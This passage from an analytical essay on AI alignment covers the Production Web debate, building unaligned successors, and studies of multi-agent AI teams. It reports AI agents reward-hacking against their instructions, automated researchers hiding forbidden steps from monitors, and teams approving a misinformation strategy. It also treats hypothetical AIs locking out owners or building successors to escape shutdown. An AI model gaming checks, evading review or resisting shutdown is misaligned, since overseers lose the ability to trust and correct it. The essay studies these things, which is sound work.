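Much of this disagreement is about how severely competition punishes a company for spending resources on people. Christiano thought the penalty was small, and gave an example. Suppose that most investors reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human welfare. In the simplest model, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested. By the time the others' wealth has grown 10,000 times, the generous investor's has grown

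10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900 times.

The generous investor's share of the world has therefore fallen by a little under a third. Christiano's rough estimate was about half. Either way, the investor is far richer than before, and the share fell over the time it takes an economy to grow 10,000-fold. Christiano thought war and the seizure of property were more plausible ways for a generous group to lose what it had.

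Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture develops that cares more about efficient business, and it makes the country richer. The other country feels threatened and lets a similar subculture develop. Each step is too small to make the two countries' leaders negotiate, but the steps add up. Critch also thought that the two subcultures might cooperate better than the countries could, because they share simple aims. He took this idea from Wei Dai, who had suggested that groups with unified values might outcompete divided ones.

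Christiano asked for an example of such cooperation. Suppose the United States and China each have firms that make widgets. If an American firm gives its methods to Chinese firms for free, it will do worse than American firms that charge for theirs. Competition will therefore favour the firms that charge, which is what Americans would want them to do. Critch replied that two automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. But two firms that cared only about their owners could do the same, so the example doesn't show why machines devoted to production would have an advantage over machines devoted to people.

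Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what companies would fix without outside help. Critch expected technology companies to try very hard to make their systems do what the companies want, so he thought an extra researcher would do more good by working on bargaining. Christiano expected customers to be reasonably happy with a system that appeared to do a good job and passed every audit, even if it was misaligned, so commercial incentives might produce only the appearance of alignment.

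### When small faults multiply

Critch complained that Christiano used "aligned" as if a system either is or isn't. He preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, partly because it is dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. If you multiply 1 by itself a million times, you still have 1. But

0.9999^1,000,000 = e^(1,000,000 × ln 0.9999) ≈ e^(−100) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴,

which is about 4 divided by a 1 followed by 44 zeros. More than half is gone after 7,000 multiplications.

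The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a group only if the members' faults multiply. They would in a long chain of command where each manager passes on 99.99 per cent of what the last one intended and nobody looks at the original order. When people work separately, their faults don't multiply. If a million shop assistants each give the right change 99.99 per cent of the time, 99.99 per cent of customers get the right change.

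Sometimes a single failure is enough to ruin everything. If a million machines each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong this year, we should expect about a hundred failures, and the chance that none goes wrong is Critch's tiny number. A hundred failures would be a catastrophe if each machine controlled a nuclear missile, but only a nuisance if the machines were cash registers.

Correction changes the result even in a long chain. Suppose that each step adds a new error of *d*, and that a review after each step removes a fraction *c* of the old error. Then

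next error = (1 − *c*) × old error + *d*,

and the error settles at *d*/*c*. If *d* is 0.0001 and each review removes one hundredth of the old error, the total never exceeds 0.01, even after a million steps. If reviews become ten times weaker, it settles at 0.1. Without any reviews it just keeps growing. So the meetings that Critch's boards cancel are what had kept the small faults from adding up.

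One reader of the exchange suggested that the whole disagreement might depend on how hard those meetings are. If a small team can bring an executive back into line in a couple of days, the executive was only slightly misaligned, and Critch's description fits. If realigning the executive takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better.

Correction only works if somebody remembers the original aim and has the power to enforce it, and if the system doesn't resist. An executive that is trying to help will want to hear about its mistakes. Critch considered whether this openness to correction might draw any nearly aligned system towards perfect alignment, but he doubted that it would work for more than a narrow range of systems. The companies in his story also run variants of the same software, so they may share faults that a company couldn't correct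 by comparing itself with the others.

Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, but he objected that the machines in the story are nowhere near 0.9999 aligned, because they know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care.

### Share value and shareholders

When Christiano asked how the goal of benefiting shareholders disappears, the engineer Eric Drexler asked whether companies have this goal today. People generally say that a company should maximise the value of its shares, but Drexler pointed out that this is a different goal from benefiting shareholders. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by locking in and then exploiting its customers, some of whom own its shares.

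It can also destroy a competitor that its own shareholders partly own. Suppose an investor owns a tenth of each of two airlines. One of them gains 100 million dollars in value by driving the other, worth 300 million, out of business. The investor gains 10 million on the first and loses 30 million on the second. The winning airline's executives have done what their bonuses reward, and they have made this owner 20 million dollars poorer. Most large investors are in a similar position, because they hold shares in many competing companies.

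Drexler's point supports Kosoy and Christiano, because a company that pursues its share price against its shareholders' interests is not aligned with them, so the Production Web needn't have started with well-aligned members. But it also supports Critch's suspicion that the trouble doesn't require any new fault in a machine. An automated executive that perfectly carried out the usual instructions would still pursue the share price, even when that harmed shareholders. Drexler thought that confusing the share price with shareholders' interests makes people complacent about corporations and undermines attempts to improve them.

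### Bob's business

Nearly everyone dislikes how all of Critch's stories end. Katja Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes a case where somebody has good reason to like the ending. Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it, and he will struggle if he doesn't. He suspects that if everybody buys such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as people running businesses buy petrol vehicles even when they expect climate change to be a catastrophe.

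The AI systems' only goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. They eventually put all the resources in the universe into many thriving twenty-first-century businesses, which makes the future worthless.

People often sort AI disasters into misuse (somebody wanted it), misalignment (only the AI wanted it), and accidents (nobody in power wanted it). Grace argues that this disaster is all three. Bob chose it knowingly, it satisfies the AI's strange values, and the legislators who left the decision to Bob may have made a mistake. The AI created an option that was better for Bob and itself but worse for the rest of the world, and they chose it together. Grace concludes that it doesn't always make sense to trace an outcome to one party's values, because outcomes come from interacting choices driven by different values.

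Grace is right that no single set of values explains this future, but we can still assess each party. The AI is not aligned with humanity. Bob is pursuing his own interests quite successfully, and he cares too little about people who will live centuries after him. This is therefore an externality of the kind Korinek and Balwit describe, with most of the victims not yet born, rather than a misaligned whole whose members are well aligned with everyone it affects. An agreement that would rescue Critch's boards wouldn't help these victims, because Bob would refuse to sign it.

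### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can build small organisations out of AI agents and compare them with one agent working alone, though nobody can run the Production Web itself as an experiment. If every agent runs on the same model, the organisation's worse behaviour can't come from having worse members.

Shen and colleagues, whose AI teams did better at business and worse at ethics, based their ten consultancy tasks on large enforcement actions by US federal agencies. In one, a regional bank wants to increase its profits. This task draws on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that had increased its profits by discriminating against borrowers. A language model graded the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7, using criteria from the constitution that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow.

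With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams did. Some single agents had refused to write a proposal, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the difference was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also found the teams' work less ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams 0.38 on average and the single agents 0.72.

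The two software tasks involved a program that recommends news articles and one that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and for its successor.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
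| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared on two kinds of task but was unchanged on the third. Shen and colleagues found no similar overall gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and teams of GPT-5-mini did worse at business because the agents couldn't reliably send each other emails in the right format.

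In the transcripts, the Claude teams behaved much like people in an office. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting profits, did not consider ethics, whereas an agent working alone handled the whole problem. When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the strategy without comment.

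### Everybody thinks it is somebody else's job

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five Claude models to look for the cause and a remedy. Their basic software team had one manager and eight programmers. For the sepsis task, the team had to write a program that would catch at least 95 per cent of cases while spending at most 1,000 dollars per patient on average. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars, discharging one cost 500, and a missed case was fatal.

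No program could meet both targets. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch 27 of them. Even with no false alarms, catching them would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between overspending and letting patients die.

The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a more capable model doesn't reliably make a better team, and a team that is safe at one task may not be safe at another.

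Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem alone because others could deal with it. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they had found it. Averaged over the models, single agents led by 24 points, but by only 4 after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This is strong but not conclusive evidence for the explanation, because another model identified the behaviours from transcripts after being told how each run ended, and on the news task the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the models.

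Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. The researchers tried a group chat, several kinds of peer review, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, teams that did this performed as well as single agents.

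This suggests that the sepsis teams failed mostly for lack of ability. The models stayed the same, and once the team had a member with the knowledge and authority to act, it behaved much as a single agent would. The evidence is imperfect, because naming a safety lead also reminds the team that safety matters. But telling everybody to care about safety was much less effective than giving one agent the job.

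In other experiments, the members themselves behaved worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 coding agents from six leading models. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by exploiting the way it is checked. The agents' instructions forbade the cheat, and agents working alone seldom used it. But cheating appeared spontaneously in teams, and it spread once the shared record contained a cheat that had passed. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating, but most agents still cheated after a warning if the record already contained an accepted cheat.

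A single agent with an empty record would also cheat if one added sentence explained how work got accepted, so the teammate's example seems to have worked partly by supplying information. In that case, the agents who behaved well alone were less aligned than they appeared, since they were willing to break the rule and just hadn't learned that doing so would help them.

A group can also acquire a preference that its members didn't have. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), by Flint and colleagues, describes how interaction between language models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or even reverse what they individually prefer. These effects don't grow steadily with the size of the group, so a test with ten agents may be a poor guide to how a hundred would behave. According to a summary from City St George's, a university in London,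 "misalignment" here means only a mismatch between what the agents prefer and what their group settles on in a simple coordination task, not a departure from human values.

### Would people do the same?

Srinivasan and colleagues compare their teams to human bystanders, whom the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied in the 1960s. In one experiment, students heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the recording cut off, 85 per cent of those who thought they were the only listener reported it, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening.

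This doesn't show that the group as a whole is worse. If five people each have a 31 per cent chance of helping, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent. The victim is then roughly as safe as with one responsible bystander. The AI teams, however, did do worse as a whole. The researchers counted whether any member had tested the program or tried to fix it, and this happened less often in the teams.

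There are several reasons to expect human teams to behave differently. Eight copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, while eight people have different training and temperaments. AI companies train their models to follow instructions closely, so an agent may stay within its assigned task where a nurse would go and complain. People also have careers and reputations to protect, which the agents did not. This could make people more willing to complain than the agents, since a death might end their careers, or less willing, since a complaint might too. The researchers also chose tasks that set safety against money, so we can't infer from the results how often ordinary work goes wrong.

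The finding from experiments with AI agents that best carries over to human groups is that well-aligned members can make up a misaligned whole. The same model treated patients more safely alone than in a team, and neither selfish members nor differences in their values can explain that. Researchers can't compare one person working alone with a team of eight copies of that person, so when a human firm behaves badly, it is always possible that it attracted or promoted the wrong people.

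### What to call the whole

Kosoy and Christiano would call the machines in the Production Web misaligned and look for the fault inside the companies. Christiano saw no reason to think the web as a whole valued production. If something in it did, either somebody had delegated to a machine with the wrong aim, or a new agent had somehow formed across the companies, and the story never described that happening.

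Critch preferred to say that people had failed to bargain. In terms of alignment, he said that the web as a whole was misaligned with human culture, although each part was aligned enough with the people who dealt with it that they let it keep running. He also declined to treat the process as an agent, so "misaligned" here has to describe where the web leads. The web isn't a coherent system, so it has no single aim that we could compare with ours.

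Rohin Shah thought the story was plausible only with both failures. This seems right, and it suggests how to tell which one matters more in a real case. Suppose the boards could sign an agreement to slow down and knew that everyone would keep it. If they signed and their machines carried it out, the problem was a coordination failure. If the machines found ways around the agreement, they were misaligned with their boards.

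We would learn nothing new about Bob from the same offer, because he doesn't want to slow down. Grace wouldn't call his future misaligned or a failure to bargain, since he and his AI made a bargain that suited them both, even though the people who lose by it weren't there to object.

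## Is an agent that builds an unaligned successor itself misaligned?

Someone else built Bob's AI and may have meant well. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano still counts an assistant as aligned if it builds an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

But building an unaligned successor is an unusually serious mistake. H can return the wrong fruit to the shop, whereas a successor (an agent that another agent builds or appoints) acts with its own abilities and may keep acting after its builder regrets it. Rohin Shah gave this mistake as an example of how even a well-meaning AI could cause human extinction.

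### Five builders and an orchard

Suppose that H is getting old and asks an assistant to build an AI to manage an orchard. The AI turns out to want as much fruit as possible this year and nothing else. It drains the well, exhausts the trees and locks H out of the controls. Five different assistants could have built this same AI:

- The unlucky builder ran every test that anyone knew of, but the fault was of a kind that nobody had discovered.
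- The careless builder skipped a standard test that takes an afternoon and would have revealed the fault.
- The gambler ran the test, worked out that there was a 5 per cent chance of this result, and switched the AI on without telling H.
- The indifferent builder wanted the fee and never thought about what would happen to the orchard.
- The saboteur wanted the orchard ruined.

| Builder | Intent-aligned with H? | Outcome-aligned with H? |
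|---|---|---|
| Unlucky | Yes | No |
| Careless | Depends on the risk H would accept, and why the builder skipped the test | No |
| Gambler | Depends on whether the builder believed H would accept the risk | No |
| Indifferent | No | No |
| Saboteur | No | No |

To judge the gambler, we need to know what H stood to gain. Suppose the orchard is worth 100 to H as it is, 120 with a good manager and nothing if it is ruined. If the AI has a probability *p* of ruining it, the orchard is worth 120 × (1 − *p*) on average under the AI, which is more than 100 as long as *p* is less than one sixth. At a 5 per cent risk the average is 114, so an H who considers only the average would accept, but an H with nothing else to live on might refuse even a 1 per cent risk.

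The gambler has to go by H's attitude to risk. A gambler who knows H would refuse and switches the AI on anyway isn't trying to do what H wants, even if they sincerely hope for a good harvest. A gambler who wrongly believes H would agree has made the same sort of mistake as the assistant with the apples. But asking would have taken only a minute, and the more the orchard matters to H, the harder it is to believe that someone trying to serve H wouldn't have asked.

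The careless builder also accepted a risk for H without finding out how large it was. If H was in a hurry and would have been happy to skip the test, skipping it was what H wanted. If H would gladly have waited an afternoon for the test, the builder's reason for skipping it matters. A builder who forgot because they were tired may still be intent-aligned with H, but one who skips the test for every client because clients never check probably isn't.

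The indifferent builder never took H's wishes into account, so H's willingness to take the risk doesn't help it in the same way, even if H would have agreed to everything.

All five builders fail on outcome alignment, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It also depends on luck. The gambler's AI had a nineteen in twenty chance of turning out well, and if it had, the gambler would have been outcome-aligned with H after making the same decision for the same reasons.

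### Where does the builder end?

These verdicts treat the AI as a separate agent from whoever built it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, questions how separate the two are. Such an agent's present actions affect its future self, just as they affect the rest of the world. For the agent, building a successor that shares its goals is therefore much the same problem as keeping its own goals from changing.

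*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) distinguishes an agent-moment, an agent at the time of a single decision, from an agent-over-time, a collection of such moments that we group under one identity. On this view, it is partly up to us whether the assistant on Monday and the AI on Friday are one agent or two.

We often have to decide whether a human group's successor is still part of the group. A charity may replace all its trustees over twenty years and still be the same charity, so if the new trustees spend its money on themselves, we say that the charity has gone wrong. If the charity sets up a trading company that later breaks away, we would probably judge the company separately. A reasonable test is whether the successor still acts in the group's name and under procedures that can correct it. By that test, the orchard AI would have been part of H's business until it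 locked H out.

If we count everything an agent gives rise to as part of that agent, we draw the boundary too widely, because every conflict is then internal and nothing can build something misaligned with itself. Treating every moment as a separate agent is too narrow, since nobody would have to answer for what they did yesterday. An agent can also change the boundary to suit itself, as a company does when it claims its subsidiary's profits but disowns the subsidiary's pollution.

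The same question arises for Wei Dai's human and oracle. Christiano judged this system not aligned in situations where the human would ask a dangerous question. Dai asked whether that meant the system was aligned while the human was still deciding what to ask, and then "due to its own incompetence became not aligned" once the oracle started working. If so, Dai concluded, intent alignment depends on the situation as well as the system. Dai wondered when anyone could then claim to have solved the problem for a given AI, and suggested it might be when we can reasonably expect to keep the AI out of situations where its alignment fails for a reasonable length of time.

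So "this agent is aligned" is incomplete without a range of situations, just as "this watch is waterproof" is incomplete without a depth. Unlike a watch, an agent brings about many of its own situations, including by building a successor. An assistant that behaves perfectly until it builds the orchard AI was never reliable over the range of situations that mattered to H.

An agent that builds an unaligned successor through bad luck doesn't become misaligned, because its motives are the same before and after. The larger system of builder and AI stops being aligned, but it makes sense to say so only if we have decided to count the two as one.

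### Would a capable agent take the risk?

An agent can have reason to avoid building an unaligned successor even if it doesn't care about people. If the orchard AI, whose goal is to grow fruit, built a cleverer manager whose goal was timber, it would get less fruit.

*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short online post, treats this as a reason for optimism. Suppose that aligning very intelligent agents is hard, and that people therefore build one with a goal they didn't intend. The agent could pursue its goal better if it were more intelligent, but its improved version might have a different goal. If the agent is about as intelligent as a person, it will realise this and won't improve itself without a guarantee that its goal will be preserved. The difficulty of alignment would therefore make a rapid takeover by self-improving AI very unlikely.

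The post makes an exception for an unaligned agent that can solve alignment. This exception is large because the agents people worry about are better than people at research. They may also face an easier version of the problem. An AI might be able to read its own goal directly, whereas humans can't write down what they want. A goal like "as much fruit as possible" is also simpler to pass on than everything H cares about.

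It can also make sense for the agent to build a successor that might not share its goal. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 if it stays as it is, 100 with a successor that shares its goal, and 0 with one that doesn't. It does better on average by building the successor whenever the chance of success is above 10 per cent. If it expects people to switch it off tomorrow, it would achieve almost nothing by staying as it is, so a much smaller chance would be enough.

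An AI that cares only about finishing today's task has no reason to mind what its successor does next year. Other agents could become more powerful without changing their goals much, by getting faster computers or running more copies of themselves. An agent that would prefer to wait before building a successor may still go ahead if a competitor won't wait.

The argument does show that a capable agent has a motive to be careful, which might slow it down. An agent trying to serve H has this motive too, since a bad successor would defeat its purpose. If it is also good at foreseeing consequences, it should build an unaligned successor only when the fault is very hard to find or when the risk seems worth taking.

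### Proving that a successor is safe

Mathematicians and AI researchers have tried to work out how an agent could be sure of its successor. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals. Those agents approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The announcement of the work, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes it as far from how a realistic AI would operate. Yudkowsky compares it to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, which doesn't give you a chess program but does show that you understand the game.

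Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, from certain axioms, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that works the same way. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because a cleverer successor is meant to think of things the builder hasn't. *Embedded Agency* compares this to planning a route to a new city without planning each turn of the wheel, trusting your future self to manage the details. Researchers call this kind of trust Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

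The builder therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If the two agents use the same axioms, this requires the builder to prove that its own proofs can be trusted. Here it runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "there is a proof of P from these axioms". Löb showed, for any axioms strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic, that

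if the axioms prove (□P → P), then they prove P.

Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. An agent that could prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy could prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, means that only agents with inconsistent axioms can give themselves this guarantee, and their guarantees are worthless.

The builder can get around it by giving the successor weaker axioms than its own. But if every generation does this, each can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of their constructions, in which an endless line of agents can each justify activating the next without any falling below a set level of deductive power. The paper also suggests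 letting the second agent think but not act, which replaces the problem with an easier one. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

An agent could also trust its successors without proof, but then it may never get anything done, a problem called the procrastination paradox. Suppose its goal is that somebody presses a button eventually. Today it reasons that it needn't press the button, because tomorrow's agent will see to it. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

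The trouble also arises outside mathematical proof, in the logics of knowledge and belief that economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent once the agents can reason about themselves, and it proposes two that avoid this.

Agents that reason with probabilities may escape the obstacle altogether, as Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013. Demski and colleagues have sketched some first results for such agents. They say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other given the chance. In their simplest theorem, an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its whole plan of action in a single calculation and only its behaviour affects the results. They find this unsatisfying because such an agent has no later decisions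 to trust. To let the agent decide case by case, they had to assume that its separate choices fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

Even a cautiously designed agent may build a successor that isn't cautious. A "quantilizer" is an agent that picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of a range of actions that people consider fairly safe, instead of looking for the very best action. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer. So H might be quite safe with a quantilizer as a manager but not at all safe with whatever it built.

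No one can currently prove that a much more capable successor is safe, so building one without proof is not in itself careless. But hardly any builders can claim to be merely unlucky if the successor turns out to be unaligned, because they know there is a risk even if they don't know what the fault will be. Most of them are gambling, and we have to ask whether the people they serve would accept the odds.

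### Sixty-nine generations

A successor may build a successor of its own. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of aligning the next, and the chances are independent, the chance that *n* generations in a row succeed is 0.99ⁿ. After 69 generations it is

0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.4998,

which is just under a half. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has made the same calculation for a method that works 99.9 per cent of the time. As The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports, the figure falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and 60 per cent after 500.

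Yudkowsky was interested in proofs because a test that catches most faults still leaves a small chance of disaster every time an agent modifies itself, and these chances accumulate. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, relying on proofs adds no new risk with each modification.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that generations fail independently. Suppose every generation uses the same method, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the method is unsound and fails every time. Each generation is still 99 per cent likely to succeed, and so is the whole line, however long it is. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that carry out long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model" and not an established law. Its evidence concerns the steps of a single task, where runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course. Generations of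 AI may behave differently, but there is no better reason to assume that their failures are independent.

The chance of failure may also change from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation is better at alignment than the last, so the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves each time. The chances then add up to no more than 2 per cent, so the whole line has a better than 98 per cent chance of staying aligned, even if it goes on for ever. If each generation is harder to align than the last, the chance of failure grows and the line will fail sooner than the simple formula predicts.

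People can sometimes correct a bad generation, as the boards in Critch's story could have corrected their executives, but only while that generation lets them.

### Aligning only the next one

Joshua Clymer thinks the chances may well improve. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is his reply to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Clymer considers an AI takeover plausible but rejects their confidence. He argues that people only have to align an AI about as capable as a good researcher, rather than one vastly cleverer than they are. That AI can then align a slightly more capable one, and so on. At each step, there are many overseers, and they are only a little less capable than the system they oversee. Clymer imagines 10,000 copies of the most trustworthy researchers working at ten times human speed.

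The first AI doesn't have to be trustworthy in every situation. Clymer describes a "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even if it could do anything it liked. Most people would fail this test. Clymer had a kind and seemingly ethical friend in college who would have replaced all living people with computing matter designed to feel as much pleasure as possible. But an AI could fail the test and still follow instructions on research projects that would take a human expert a year. People could ask it to build an AI that reliably follows instructions on two-year projects, then ask that AI to build the next, until they had one they could trust with much more.

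Clymer suggests that AIs that can manage only one-year projects could train an AI for two-year projects by having many of them work together to grade it. They could also give it problems whose answers they know but withhold from it, such as forecasting events that have already happened.

One commenter objected that if alignment has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each step, the chance for the whole plan follows from simple multiplication. This is right, but the result depends on the number of steps. If each AI can handle projects twice as long as the last, it takes ten steps to get from one year to about a thousand, and 0.98¹⁰ is about 82 per cent. That is much too low when everyone's survival is at stake, though failure is still far from certain.

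The same commenter thought that different levels of capability bring different kinds of problems. Learning to stop one model from making up facts doesn't help much with stopping the next one from flattering its users. The commenter compared alignment to computer security, where fixing old holes has never eliminated them all because new features keep creating more. Clymer's plan requires the chance of failure at each step to stay low or fall, which may not happen if the comparison is apt.

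The plan also needs a first AI that is already aligned, and the commenter warned against mistaking systems that aren't yet dangerous for aligned ones. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, shares part of this worry in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Hubinger thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, but that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem, where they can still read what a model did and see whether it was bad. Hubinger wants AI to do most of the later research, but notes that people would first have to align that AI, which might already require solving some of the hard problems.

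Clymer grants that AI systems might be plotting against their developers by the time they can do a year's research, but argues that nobody knows whether they will be, so the risk could be anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent. That seems a fair reply to someone who is nearly certain that the systems will be plotting. It is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to start the chain, since an H who was told that the chance of ruin was between 10 and 90 per cent would probably keep the old manager.

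### A builder that intended nothing

The best-known example of a successor with different aims is humans, who were produced by natural selection, a process with no aims. It favoured genes that spread, but people want food, company and sex, and often use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to AI training, which rewards certain behaviour but may produce an agent that wants something else when it has new options.

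Clymer answers that the comparison is weak, because most people still want children. They also usually want children of their own, and don't use sperm banks to find a genetically superior father. If people's desires stayed this close to what natural selection favoured through changes as large as farming and cities, AI's goals might stay just as close to what its training favoured.

Some people go further and count humans as an example of successful alignment, because a population of more than eight billion is a good result by the standard of copying genes. On this view, a real failure would be a species that became intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out, and nobody has found the remains of one. But that is weak evidence. We wouldn't be here to discuss it if our own ancestors had died out this way, and there may be no other examples because intelligence like ours is rare.

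Natural selection doesn't belong with the five kinds of builder in the orchard, because it had no goals. For the same reason, it can't have been careless or indifferent, it makes no sense to ask whether it was intent-aligned, and people aren't being disloyal to it. We can only compare what it favoured with what people do.

The example is still relevant to the other builders, because it shows that an agent can get its aims from a process without sharing the aims of that process or of anyone else. A builder's good intentions are therefore poor evidence about what its successor wants, and a bad successor is poor evidence that its builder had bad intentions.

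### AI systems that align other AI systems

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own AI systems. Those systems can't yet design and develop a successor without people, but the company thinks they could do so sooner than most institutions are ready for.

People are handing alignment research over to AI, along with other work. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that repairs safety failures in language models, such as flattery and political bias, with very little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one, which is a small version of the step that Clymer's plan repeats. The agents did better than human researchers.

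Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran a broader test. They chose ten failures, including deception, leaking private information and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and, for each, a small open model that showed it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, explained it in a short paper, got a monitor's approval for the code, trained the model for about half an hour and checked its score. It repeated this process for up to two days.

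The score measured how much of the gap between the untreated model and perfect behaviour a method had closed. It combined several benchmarks, and a method had to improve on every one to score above zero. The best method for each failure closed between 26 per cent of the gap (for giving in to users) and 96 per cent (for exploiting flaws in how a task is marked). For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

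The researchers also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to come up with ideas. The agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas as the agents could, so this shows the value of trial and error at least as much as better judgement. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher $150.

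In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 helped align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by training it on only about 2,400 examples. The trained model's alignment scores came close to those of the version Anthropic released. However, Chen and colleagues measured only the same ten failures, and they warn that the finding doesn't cover alignment as a whole.

Monitoring caught these agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others made training data that imitated the benchmark. Some hid a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, to get past the review. Hiding a step is hard to explain as a lack of skill, since the agent must in some sense register that the reviewer would object. In those runs, the agent wasn't trying to do what the researchers wanted.

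Honest agents could also lead people astray. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers agents that do alignment research without any hidden agenda and then estimate how likely the next generation is to be safe. Benchmarks can show whether a model flatters people, but neither people nor AI can easily check the answers to many of the most important questions. Errors in those answers would survive, and the online summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explains that the agents would tend to err in the same direction because they share weights, training and methods.

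Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the studies all rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as one in ten. A builder who multiplied the chances together in the second case would, in good faith, tell H that the model was almost certainly safe, and H would accept the risk without an accurate estimate of it.

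## If people build AI they cannot align, is humanity misaligned?

One reader objected to the post arguing that a capable agent would be careful about improving itself. If every agent avoided building successors that might not share its goals, humans would see that building unaligned AI was a bad idea and not do it, so nobody would have to worry about it. Yet companies are training systems that some of their own researchers don't know how to control. Another reader thought the answer depended on how much risk an agent was willing to take, since an agent that refused every risk could never do anything.

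This is a good objection to the post, because the post's argument covers any agent about as intelligent as a person. But the objection treats humanity as a single builder that considered the odds of aligning AI and decided to build it anyway.

### Who is the builder?

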